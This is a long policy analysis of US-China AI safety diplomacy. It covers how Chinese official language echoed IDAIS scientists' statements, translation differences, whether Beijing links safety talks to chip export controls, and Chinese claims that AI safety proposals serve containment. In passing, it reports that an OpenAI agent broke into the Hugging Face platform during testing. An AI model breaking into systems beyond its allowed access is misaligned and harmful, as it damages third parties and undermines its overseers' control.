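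"Global public good" is the phrase closest to official Chinese language. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Safety research often meets this definition, since any laboratory can try a published method for detecting deceptive models. AI itself fits badly because chips are scarce and companies can refuse to sell access to their models.

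The IDAIS scientists used the phrase "global public good" before it appeared in the Chinese texts on AI governance compared here. The October 2023 Initiative does not use it, but the Oxford statement of the same month describes AI safety as a global public good. The Chinese version of that statement uses 共同利益 ("common interest") instead. The Chinese versions did not use 公共产品, the standard term for a public good, until the Venice statement, whose title includes the phrase.

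The July 2025 Action Plan calls AI itself "an international public good that benefits humanity". Around the same time, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "artificial intelligence is a global public good", according to *Toward a Shared Future*, from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC. A year later Xi instead described China as a provider of international public goods relating to AI, citing as examples a UN resolution, several Chinese plans and the new organisation in Shanghai.

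This order of events makes it unlikely that the scientists took the phrase from the Initiative. It is weaker evidence that Beijing took it from them. Xue Lan and Fu Ying both signed the Venice statement and have contacts in government, so they could have passed the phrase on. But Chinese officials had been calling the Belt and Road programme an international public good for years, and could easily have extended the term to AI on their own.

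Calling AI safety a public good implies that governments should pay for safety research and share the results, but a company can still keep its most capable model to itself. Calling AI itself a public good implies that a country that restricts chips or models is withholding something that belongs to everyone. A Chinese diplomat could cite the Venice statement in support of the second claim, and a listener who had not read it might not notice that it refers to AI safety. This would co-opt the statement even if nobody had steered the meeting.

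People can also drop the word "safety" without any political purpose. Nathan Gardels edits Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. The title of his article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* is correct, but in the text he praises the scientists for finding common ground on "regulating AI as a global public good".

The phrase "early-warning thresholds" is more likely to have entered Chinese usage through the dialogues. In Venice the scientists used it for capability levels at which developers should start more rigorous checks. Five months later CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety bodies, proposed early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks in its Paris document. Several Venice signatories worked at institutions in that network. But the idea could have come from elsewhere, since the Venice statement itself builds on AI companies' voluntary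 policies.

The phrase "reckless competition" may also have passed from a scientists' statement into official Chinese language. The Oxford scientists asked governments to rein in such competition, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" at Davos in January 2025, in the English wording that MIRI quotes. The phrase is common enough, though, that he probably didn't need a source. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency ITU, credits the Ditchley and Beijing statements with informing later official negotiations, but that doesn't mean they supplied the negotiators' wording.

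### London in English and Chinese

Tsinghua published two accounts of the London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Chinese one, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), came from Ya-Qin Zhang's institute on 27 May and begins with Zhang. The English one came from Andrew Yao's institute a week later and begins its list of participants with Yao. This is the most obvious difference in emphasis, and it has more to do with university publicity than with foreign policy.

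Both accounts summarise the warnings about cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control over AI, but omit the special responsibility of the United States and China, the proposed legal compact and the limits on open-weight models. A Chinese official might prefer to leave out these points. However, the summaries are only a few paragraphs long, and they also omit the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which no government would be likely to object to in a university press release. The editors did not hide the omitted points, since the Chinese page carries the full statement in both languages and the English page links to it.

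The translation of the statement shows some differences too:

| Subject | English text | Meaning of the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Main recommendation | States should commit to prevention efforts | States should commit to joint prevention efforts |
| Testing of models | Leading countries should build "domestic capacity" | Leading countries should build 自主 capacity, meaning independent or self-directed |
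| Non-state actors | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and willing to misuse AI | Actors without government authorisation, whether organised groups or individuals, with motives such as ideology or money |
| Damage from cyberattacks | Some damage is now likely | Some damage is now hard to avoid |
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |

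The word 自主 (zizhu) is the most likely to interest someone looking for official influence. Chinese policy documents use it for technological self-reliance, so an official could read the sentence as support for building Chinese tests instead of depending on American ones. But it is also an ordinary word, and the translators used it again near the end of the statement for "autonomous" AI systems.

The definition of non-state actors could matter in practice. A private hacking firm that works for a government is arguably a non-governmental entity under the English text, but the Chinese text excludes it because it has that government's approval. That would suit any state that hires such firms, though the translators may not have intended it. The Chinese definition also mentions ideological and economic motives, which the English one does not, so the translators may have been working from another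 draft. That would also explain the mismatch in dollars and lives.

In the English version of the Oxford statement, the scientists wrote that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but in the Chinese version they wrote that it will. The stronger Chinese wording suggests that no official edited the translation to play down the dangers of AI.

### What Chinese officials and state media did with the statements

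Co-optation could also happen after a meeting, if officials quoted the scientists as independent support. The major official texts from the last two Shanghai conferences don't quote them this way. The 2025 Action Plan does not mention the IDAIS meeting that had just ended in the city. In his 2026 speech, Xi warned about loss of control and objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an objection Fortune (2026) reported in the context of American-led technology restrictions. He did not cite the scientists on either point.

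Xinhua's report on the new organisation quotes Xi, Guterres and the president of Kazakhstan. Guterres said in Shanghai that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, which is close to Beijing's position. With that quote from the UN Secretary-General, Chinese editors had little need for a scientists' statement, especially one that calls for outside audits of AI laboratories.

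These are only a few texts, all connected with large conferences, and Chinese state media publish an enormous amount, so an editorial somewhere may well have quoted the Venice or London statement selectively. The clearest publicity in China for any statement so far came from Tsinghua, for the London statement. Tsinghua is a state university, but it was promoting its own professors.

### Sincere agreement and missing subjects

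Similar wording in Chinese policy and the scientists' statements doesn't show why the scientists chose it. The Initiative and several IDAIS statements call for human control over AI, but Russell and Bengio had their own reasons to want that, and so did the Chinese scientists who worried about losing control of AI before 2023. Clauses that contradict or go beyond Chinese policy are more useful evidence, because they make it unlikely that officials closely controlled the drafting. However, an official might let scientists ask for chip-based verification on the assumption that no government would agree to it.

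Steering could also work by keeping subjects out of the statements. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements contain nothing about censorship, surveillance of citizens or governments' own use of AI in war. The Initiative asks major countries to be prudent about military AI, so the scientists wrote less on that subject than the Chinese foreign ministry did. In London they described the cyber threat as coming from non-state actors, although they acknowledged that until recently mainly states had such capabilities. This meant they did not have to discuss whether Chinese or American government hackers were using AI.

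A Chinese professor could not safely sign a paragraph on censorship. The Western scientists would have known this without being told, and may never have proposed such a paragraph. Washington also has reasons to keep its military and intelligence agencies out of a joint statement, so their omission suits both governments. A group seeking signatures from both countries on preventing a catastrophe would probably choose much the same subjects without any interference.

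Earlier drafts would help to distinguish between these explanations, and two versions of the Venice statement are public. The version Gardels printed calls for research funding that would eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending, while the version in IDAIS's name calls for "a significant fraction". Gardels's version also defines proof of safety as showing a low probability of harm in a transparent way, while the IDAIS version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Gardels gets the site of the first IDAIS meeting wrong in the same article, but differences this large are unlikely to be copying errors. He doesn't explain them, and a vaguer spending target would have suited both a company in California and a ministry in Beijing.

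## Tying safety cooperation to the lifting of export controls

The IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London contain no request for Washington to sell China more chips, and neither does the organisers' summary of the 2025 Shanghai statement. Export controls remain a Chinese grievance in official talks and in some unofficial ones. The fear is of linkage, in which Beijing would offer or withhold cooperation on AI safety depending on what Washington did about chips.

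### What the controls restrict

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable AI models. The United States restricted sales of these chips to China in 2022, citing national security, and a year later stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through affiliates abroad. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), many Chinese companies then rented computing power from data centres in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia.

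On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted chip rental by Chinese companies. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, suppliers now need a US licence if they know their chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides substantial computing power to companies based in China. Chinese companies can still buy some older chips under licence, up to Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer Nvidia's best. Other rules cover chipmaking equipment and companies on the Entity List.

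### Complaints and conditions

A Chinese delegate at a safety meeting practises linkage if he makes cooperation conditional on the easing of export controls, for example by saying that there will be no reporting of AI incidents until they ease. A delegate who calls the controls unfair but still discusses how to report incidents has not done this. Often a delegate will say something vaguer, such as that Beijing finds it hard to trust American proposals while the controls keep tightening. That could be a threat or an accurate description of opinion in Beijing.

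The threat also has to be credible. Washington must want something from Beijing and believe that Beijing would withhold it. A threat to withhold safety cooperation is less credible because China would also suffer from an escaped AI system or an AI-assisted epidemic.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Chinese side, and Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House chaired the American one, according to a translation of the Chinese readout in Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. According to the Chinese government's English account, the two sides exchanged views on AI risks, and China made clear its "solemn position" on American restrictions.

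Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that US officials raised concerns of their own about how China used AI.

A later Geopolitechs article, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026), is harsher on the Chinese side. Its writer, a Chinese participant in Track II meetings, says the delegation concentrated on criticising US restrictions. Some Americans complained privately that the delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussion never seriously reached the risks of the most advanced models. This account is second-hand, but it fits the choice of Yang as chair, since a diplomat who handles relations with the United States knows the dispute over restrictions well and probably knows much less about testing models.

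RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, concluded soon afterwards that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the US-China relationship. Still, China did not make its complaint a condition for cooperation. Later in 2024, while the chip controls were still in force, Beijing accepted the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, which AI Safety in China traces to the Geneva talks.

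### Beijing's terms before the September 2026 talks

Beijing came closer to setting conditions in August 2026, when the two governments were preparing to resume talks. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a post attacking Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Bloomberg reported the terms the next day in an article that Deccan Chronicle carried as *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Before any "substantive" discussions, Washington would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The participants would also have to jointly distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition".

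Bloomberg's full report, which Perfil published in Spanish as *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, mentions no demand about chips. The first condition is reciprocity on safety itself. A Chinese official might use the second to argue that chip controls are about competition, not security, but the post, as Bloomberg reported it, does not include that argument.

The terms were also unofficial, coming from an account that Bloomberg described as often signaling official thinking. The Commerce Ministry was more accommodating on 9 September, just after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model to imitate the output of a stronger one. The ministry said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).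 It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation, but did not threaten to cancel the talks.

The two sides then met in New York on 20 September. No report says that Washington had satisfied the August terms, although Beijing could argue that the meeting was not substantive. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

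The setting of the talks matters more for linkage than the post does. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that they took place within the eighth round of US-Chinese trade consultations. The same round covered tariff cuts and plans for councils on trade and investment. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the delegations, spend much of their time trading economic concessions, so a bargain over chips and safety would be easier to propose there than among computer scientists. The setting was not a Chinese trap, since Washington already expected Bessent to lead its side by early May, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Geopolitechs cites.

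### What Chinese participants say in unofficial meetings

The Geopolitechs writer gives the most direct account of how the subject comes up in Track II. The writer says Chinese policymakers and people in industry still concentrate on practical issues, starting with American chip restrictions, followed by filing models with regulators, content rules, chatbots that imitate people, and copyright in training data. American participants mostly want to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control.

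The rest of the list counts against reading this as steering. Copyright and model filing are domestic problems for Chinese companies and give Beijing no leverage over Washington, so a delegation under orders to press the Americans on chips would have little reason to spend time on them. The list looks more like the concerns of people who work in the Chinese AI industry, who would put chips near the top without any instruction.

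Later, however, the article describes chip controls as an obstacle to safety cooperation. The writer reports that many Chinese policy analysts find it hard to believe that American safety proposals are about mutual security while Washington tightens export controls on computing power. Some also fear that joint testing would let American agencies collect intelligence on Chinese companies. The writer does not say that Chinese participants refuse to discuss safety until the controls are lifted.

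Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, makes a narrower request in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is a mild form of linkage, since she does not ask for existing restrictions to be repealed. She also criticises her own government for not stating a clear agenda for the talks, which a participant on a strict official brief would probably have left out.

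### The October 2025 consensus agreement

Former officials, academics and business people from the United States and China met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025 for the eighth round of the Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy. Their text, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), has separate chapters on semiconductors and AI.

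Both delegations expected Washington to keep restricting the most advanced AI chips. They recommended that the two governments move from broad restrictions towards permits for chips whose uses have no national security implications. A joint technical group would clarify the criteria for export licences and set up a process for taking companies and technologies off control lists. They suggested a similar framework for China's controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronics. Most of this would help Chinese companies, but in return the Chinese delegates included rare earths and acknowledged that China could lose market share because of its own restrictions.

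The AI chapter proposes joint work on red lines, a mutual ban on cyberattacks against AI data centres, and talks on compatible testing methods. None of these safety proposals depends on the chip recommendations. The delegates also wanted leading labs and safety experts to hold a dialogue on loss of control that is "not subject to bilateral pressures". A Chinese delegation trying to use safety as leverage would be unlikely to have agreed to that phrase.

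The semiconductor chapter reflects the makeup of the two delegations, which both included people from industries that export rules affect. The Chinese side included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, and Li Wei, an executive at a group that makes silicon wafers. Xiao also attended. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the eight Americans, who included an executive from an American technology trade association.

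Chinese companies have differing interests in export controls. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment hurt Chinese chip companies, but restrictions on American chips help them by removing competition. After the November 2026 rule, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent while those of AI developers fell, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

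Chips are a normal topic for a dialogue about the digital economy, so raising them there was not an attempt to divert the discussion. The same paragraphs would be much more surprising in a statement by IDAIS scientists.

### Public messaging

Chinese officials speaking in public usually discuss chips and AI safety separately. Before the May 2026 summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and for checking the brakes before setting off. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which reported the interview, mentions no condition about chips. Guo Jiakun's offer in September to continue the AI dialogue also set no such condition, though Xinhua quotes him asking for relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any complaint.

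Think tanks and state media mix the two subjects more freely. A centre at Fudan University discussed the May summit alongside a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Global Times' report on the November summit included Xi's call for joint work on AI risks and, a few paragraphs later, a complaint from He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization about the new chip rule. He Weiwen wanted Washington to take concrete steps to repair the damage, but he was talking about economic relations and did not suggest that Beijing should stop discussing safety in the meantime.

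The November rule tested whether Beijing would go further. Washington issued it three days before Trump met Xi, which was almost exactly what Xiao had asked governments not to do. Both Chinese ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But at the summit the two sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing did not visibly withhold anything on safety. If it cancelled the official round due on 27 November over chips, that would be the best evidence so far that it ties safety cooperation to export controls.

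### A trade negotiation or a fair objection

People who see linkage as steering argue that it changes the purpose of a meeting. Scientists gather to discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities, but a few participants keep returning to chips until time runs out. The participants can't settle the matter because they have no authority to lift American export controls or make Chinese commitments in exchange. The Geneva talks best support this reading. The record of unofficial dialogues supports it less well, since the Geopolitechs writer describes American participants getting as far as proposing built-in shutdown mechanisms for advanced models.

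Discussing chips also gives the other participants useful information. If Chinese experts distrust American safety proposals because of the controls, the Americans designing those proposals need to know, even if they hear it from someone who cleared the message with a ministry.

The Chinese argument is strong in some cases. If both governments agreed to cap the computing power used to train new models, the leading country would keep its lead, and the country that could not buy the best chips would have promised not to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to proposing this combination of a cap and chip restrictions in September 2026, when he called for a global slowdown and for continued restrictions on chip sales to China (Business Standard, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Bessent described the "substantial lead"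 of American labs as the best protection against foreign AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). Given such statements, a Chinese official can reasonably ask whether a limit on Chinese training would be meant to preserve that lead.

The argument is much weaker against testing and incident reporting. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, and a company short of chips can still report that its model broke into someone else's servers. Export controls don't justify releasing an untested model. American participants told the Geopolitechs writer that these measures were in both sides' interest and were not a concession by either. If they are right, Beijing has no reason to demand something in return for taking part, nor does Washington have reason to treat China's participation as a favour.

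### Chips and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Some American officials would also object to linkage because they see the export controls as a safety measure, not just a trade matter, and would be giving up one safety measure to get another if they traded chips for incident reporting. If a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the time before other developers match it gives defenders a chance to repair their systems. Selling more chips to China would probably shorten that time. Chinese companies also publish many of their models with open weights, so attackers elsewhere could use them.

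It is uncertain how long the controls delay Chinese AI development. Geopolitechs cites estimates from early 2026 that put Chinese models roughly seven or eight months behind the best American ones. It also cites the view of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that the controls slowed Chinese companies at first but that the companies then adapted. The 2025 consensus agreement says much the same. The November rule may have changed this. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the performance gap could widen through 2027, and a Chinese industry analyst agreed that it could last for quite some time.

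A delay of several months is worth having if defenders use it. But the controls can't protect against accidents in American labs, such as one Xiao's article cites, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. The controls also push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Alibaba is training its next models on chips it designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The Venice scientists hoped that mechanisms on chips might one day let states verify each other's claims. That would be harder if the two countries no longer used the same hardware.

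Gulf News also reports that China has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can be used for hacking. Beijing thus accepts part of the American reasoning, so it can't easily argue that restricting AI technology for security reasons is always illegitimate.

### Whether linkage has worked

Washington has both loosened and tightened its export policy on the H200 since late 2025, which allows a rough test. The dates and figures below come mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

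| Date | US decision on chips | Official safety talks at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Allows sales of the H200 to China | None since Geneva |
| January 2026 | Publishes a rule under which officials consider H200 licences case by case | None |
| By 11 May 2026 | Approves 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested | Trump and Xi agree to restart talks days later |
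| 16 November 2026 | Restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Trump and Xi meet three days later |

The main concession came when there were no official safety talks to reward, and the restriction came while talks were active and Beijing was cooperating. Successful linkage would have produced nearly the opposite pattern, and none of these reports attributes any of the decisions to safety cooperation.

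Chinese companies also sought better terms through Nvidia. According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Nvidia showed Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other companies the proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026, and the lawyer passed their position on to US officials. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of their changes. The licences led to few sales. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s that month.

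US officials told the Los Angeles Times in late November that export controls were not up for negotiation (*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026), although Daniel Remler, an analyst at a Washington think tank, expected the Chinese to raise them anyway. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

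Beijing has had more success by linking chips to minerals, which American factories need and China can withhold. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying the United States with critical minerals. Even this bargain did not stop the November rule, but on 24 November Beijing still extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

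Good relations may still have given China more time before the November rule. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent spent months pushing for the rule, and that Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who opposed a commercial fight with Beijing delayed it. The AI talks were part of that courtship, as were aircraft orders, tariffs and minerals, and the reporting doesn't show how much the AI talks contributed to the delay.

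## The Chinese claim that AI safety talk serves containment

Chinese officials and commentators accuse Americans who warn about dangerous AI of helping Washington hold back China's rise, a policy that Chinese writers call containment. If this is true, Western scientists at the dialogues may, much like their Chinese colleagues, be sincere in what they say but still useful to a government.

### The argument

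A Track II participant writing in Geopolitechs reported a common version of the claim in May 2026. Some Chinese observers think the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

- Washington sees AI as a contest with China and wants to stay ahead.
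- When China gets close, Washington proposes rules, because a rule that slows everyone leaves the leader in front.
- The Americans who talk most about safety also want to keep advanced chips out of China.
- China should therefore treat safety proposals and chip controls as parts of one policy.

AI safety talk could serve containment even if everyone involved were sincere. A researcher who fears AI could still propose a limit whose main effect is to keep American companies ahead.

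The claim about timing fits the record poorly. The Biden administration held the Geneva talks in May 2024, when the American lead looked larger than it did two years later. Through most of 2025, as Chinese models caught up, the Trump administration showed little interest in safety talks. In November 2026 it tightened chip restrictions while talks were under way. Washington seems to pursue safety rules alongside restrictions, or neglect the rules, without much regard to the size of its lead.

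The Geopolitechs writer gives a reason why a shrinking lead might matter now. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If Washington made companies submit such models for review before release, American developers would slow down and Chinese ones would catch up faster, so American officials would want China to adopt similar reviews. The writer also gives a reason that doesn't depend on who is ahead. If only one country restricted access to these models, terrorists and criminals could get them from the other.

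Some Chinese experts also ask why Americans should lead the conversation on safety. China has AI rules that involve many agencies, while the United States has no general federal AI law. If the US government were really worried, they argue, it would regulate its own companies before trying to persuade anyone else. American participants reply that California has a law on advanced AI, and that federal rules on consumer protection and cybersecurity already apply. These laws answer the charge that America has no regulation, but the experts' point about priorities is reasonable.

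### The exchange of September 2026

The argument got its best evidence from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

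In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep limiting chip sales to China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a Global Times report republished by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

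The Global Times replied the next day with an editorial calling it a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* gives the fullest summary. The editorial accused Amodei of wanting to cut off China's supplies first, then negotiate a joint slowdown once the gap had widened. It accepted that AI could escape control and that this was a problem for all of humanity, but argued that shutting China out would make a loss of control more likely.

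China Daily followed on 14 September. Its editorial called the American proposal "self-serving" and compared the three companies to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. The editorial said the executives aimed to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

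The two papers disagreed about who was behind the proposal. The Global Times described it as a defence of Washington's hegemony, while China Daily described companies responding partly to "regulatory pressure coming from Washington", which makes the companies look less like instruments of the US government.

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Many reports took this as dismissing warnings about AI, but Mint reports that a journalist had asked Guo whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, and quotes him criticising "threat narratives" and "malicious competition". These look like two translations of the same answer. If so, Guo was probably complaining about fear of China rather than fear of AI, and his remark is weak evidence of whether Beijing takes the technical dangers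 seriously.

Beijing was publicising some of those dangers itself. The standards committee's warning about self-improving AI came out the same day as the China Daily editorial.

### Chen Yixin's list of dangers

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also published an article on the risks of AI, in the internet regulator's magazine *China Cyberspace*. Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), found that the article did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) reports that the article ran in the magazine's eighth issue of the year. So Chen had probably finished it before Amodei's essay appeared.

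His first concern was that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours, which would directly threaten China's political system and ideology. He then discussed cyberattacks, naming Mythos and an OpenAI model, followed by foreign spying and leaks by Chinese people who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. The other risks he listed included the strain on social governance and AI's growing role in war.

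In the remaining item, Chen made the containment argument without naming the United States. He wrote that countries with an advantage in AI restrict others "in the name of safeguarding national security", using entity lists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source models. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* read this as criticism of Washington. Chen thus counted American restrictions among the dangers of AI, alongside cyberattacks and disinformation. He proposed more research on chips and other core technologies as one remedy. A delegate who accepted his reasoning could raise export controls at a safety meeting and sincerely believe that they were relevant.

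In Chen's list, the political danger comes from people who use AI against the Party, and the remedy is stronger Party leadership. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* made him sound closer to Amodei than he was by describing him as warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Party control. An unnamed US official told the newspaper that Chen's article reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing was approaching AI safety in the coming talks as a matter of rivalry, not as a shared humanitarian mission (Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of the report).

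Gao's point has opposite implications for the unofficial dialogues. An official who sees safety mainly as protection against foreign enemies would have little interest in a scientists' statement about machines that deceive their developers, and so little reason to interfere with it. But he might also see no value in letting the scientists meet foreigners.

### Sincere believers outside the government

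Chinese AI engineers also make the accusation, sometimes more angrily than the government does. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog on 13 September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. He feared that a few companies would hold the best systems and everyone else would have only weak ones. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026) calls this comparison abhorrent in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive, and some Chinese media outlets, including a state-owned one, covered it sympathetically.

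Liu does not write like someone following a script. He cut short a passage about communism because he worried about the censors. He described himself as trapped in an "arms race" that would soon make his own skills obsolete, a complaint that many American safety advocates would share. If someone like Liu raised containment at a dialogue, it would be wrong to infer that an official had asked him to.

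Critics also often suspect commercial motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have a short-term incentive to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. He objected that the essay put safety, national security and commercial interests into one framework. Western critics make the same complaint. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and cited his remark to CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China".

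Zhang thinks Chinese observers often underestimate how sincere Americans are. At a conference in Seoul, she explained to a Chinese AI professional that Amodei believes in democracy and thinks AI will be a great source of national power, so he wants democracies to have the best AI. The man was baffled that Amodei had no further motive. She writes that political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot and miss both Americans' convictions and their disagreements with one another. Chinese engineers used to see their American counterparts as colleagues, she adds, but some now conclude that the Americans are motivated only by hostility to China.

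Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Her reading fits the September documents. The standards body could warn about self-improving AI on the same day that China Daily attacked Amodei because Amodei, besides describing a danger, was proposing to keep China behind.

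Schaefer adds that openly published models have become part of China's geopolitical position. Roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. A safety rule against publishing model weights would therefore fall heavily on China, even if the rule's drafters never considered containment.

### Whom safety proposals would bind

The claim is strongest against Anthropic. Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A few days later, his head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a Washington forum that "You cannot do safety from second place." The company openly says it wants the United States to stay ahead, so a Chinese reader does not have to look for a hidden agenda.

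Amodei's reason is that a slowdown would be unsafe if others used it to overtake. On this view, chip controls give American companies time to slow down without losing their lead. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported that he told CBS his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow too. The reasoning is coherent, but it requires China to accept a handicap so that its rival can be careful, and a Chinese official could fully agree about the danger and still refuse.

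The measures in the essay also differ in purpose. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists three that the Global Times objected to: the ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights against theft. The chip ban is meant to hold China back, but protecting model weights is ordinary security. Chen wants Chinese organisations to stop leaking data to foreigners for similar reasons.

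Many of Amodei's proposals would bind American companies first. His evaluators would work inside American laboratories, and the agreed limits on pace would apply to companies in democracies before any deal with Beijing. Without the chip controls, such a slowdown would help Chinese developers catch up. Trump opposed the slowdown partly for that reason, and claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He was reacting to the essay's limits on American companies, while the Global Times was reacting to its limits on China.

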